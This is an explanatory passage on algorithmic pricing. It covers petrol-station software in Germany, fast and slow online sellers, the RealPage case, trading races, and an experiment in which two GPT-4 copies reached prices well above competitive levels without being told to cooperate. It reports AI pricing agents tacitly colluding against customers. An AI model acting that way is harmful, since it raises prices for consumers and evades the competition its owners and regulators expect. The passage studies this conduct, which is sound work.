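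Adopting the software raised profit margins by about 9 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, and rose by 28 per cent if both did. Better demand prediction alone would not easily explain this pattern, since a single adopter or a local monopolist should also have benefited from it. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests that the programs, or their owners, needed time to learn.

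The researchers saw only prices, so they could not tell what the programs had learned. They may also have misclassified some of the stations. Stations may have adopted the software because they expected higher margins anyway, so the researchers relied on differences in how widely each brand had adopted it. That method works only if a brand's decision did not affect local margins in some other way.

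Speed alone could produce part of the effect. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) studied large online shops selling allergy medicines in the United States. Some could change their prices within hours, while others did so only once a week. A slow shop has less reason to set a low price if it knows that a fast one will automatically match or undercut whatever it charges. In their model, prices then rise above the competitive level even though no program has learned to punish anyone and the sellers are not colluding in the usual sense.

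Prices may also be high simply because rivals get their pricing software from the same supplier. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data that it used to help them all charge tenants more. Programs that draw on a shared pool of private information are closer to the merged agents discussed earlier than to separate competitors that have each learned to keep prices high.

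### Language models that set prices

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy received recent prices and profits and could save notes on its plans. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. Over 300 rounds, the models reached prices well above the competitive level.

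Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on prices. One version included a reminder that a lower price usually brings more sales, while another put more emphasis on protecting profits. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but higher with the second. The models' notes also contained more concern about starting a price war with the second prompt, and when the researchers altered the notes to include that concern, the models chose higher prices.

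A language model is trained on many accounts of price wars, so it does not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn that a rival may retaliate. It might also have recognised the experiment as a textbook problem. Both sellers were copies of the same model and so reasoned alike, which makes the result a poor guide to a market where different developers' models compete under instructions from different owners. Yao and colleagues' bidding experiments suggest that a less patient owner could also end a truce by changing one line of the prompt.

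### Why some programs race and others hold back

The programs in these markets differ more in what happens to a competitor that comes second than in how far ahead they can predict. A petrol station that charges a cent more than its neighbour loses only some of its customers, while a trading program that arrives a millionth of a second late gets nothing from that race. When the winner takes the whole prize, even a tiny advantage is worth paying for, and the loser cannot recover its loss by responding afterwards.

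How quickly a rival responds matters more when a competitor's gain would otherwise last. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a profit of 10 cents a litre, making €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and wins half of the other's customers, it sells 750 litres an hour at a profit of 8 cents a litre and makes €60. If the rival takes a day to match the cut, the first station makes an extra €240. If the rival's program matches it in five minutes, the gain is only 83 cents. Each station then makes €40 an hour while the lower price lasts.

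Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to the authorities almost immediately, and phone apps pass the prices on to drivers. The rule was meant to help customers find cheap petrol, but it also lets every station's software detect a rival's price cut within minutes. Trading firms see prices far sooner than that, but to sustain a truce over speed they need to see each other's investments in it. A firm can build a new microwave link in secret, and its rivals may learn of it only when they start losing races to trade. They may then need months to catch up, and the faster firm keeps winning in the meantime.

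Having fewer rivals makes restraint easier but is not enough to produce it. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits were 85 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly levels with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. The German effect in two-station towns appeared only when both stations used the software. Six firms won most of the London races and met hundreds of times a day in the same shares, so they should have had many chances to develop a truce. They kept racing, probably because each could upgrade without the others seeing and outsiders could enter if the leaders slowed down.

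Changing the rules had a quick effect on some of the races. A five-second trading halt stopped the fall in the Chicago futures contract, and sealed bids ended much of the open bidding on Ethereum. In both cases, whoever ran the market or supplied its software could decide when an order counted. Petrol stations stopped undercutting one another without such an authority, and their customers might have been better off if one had made the stations' prices harder for rivals to see.
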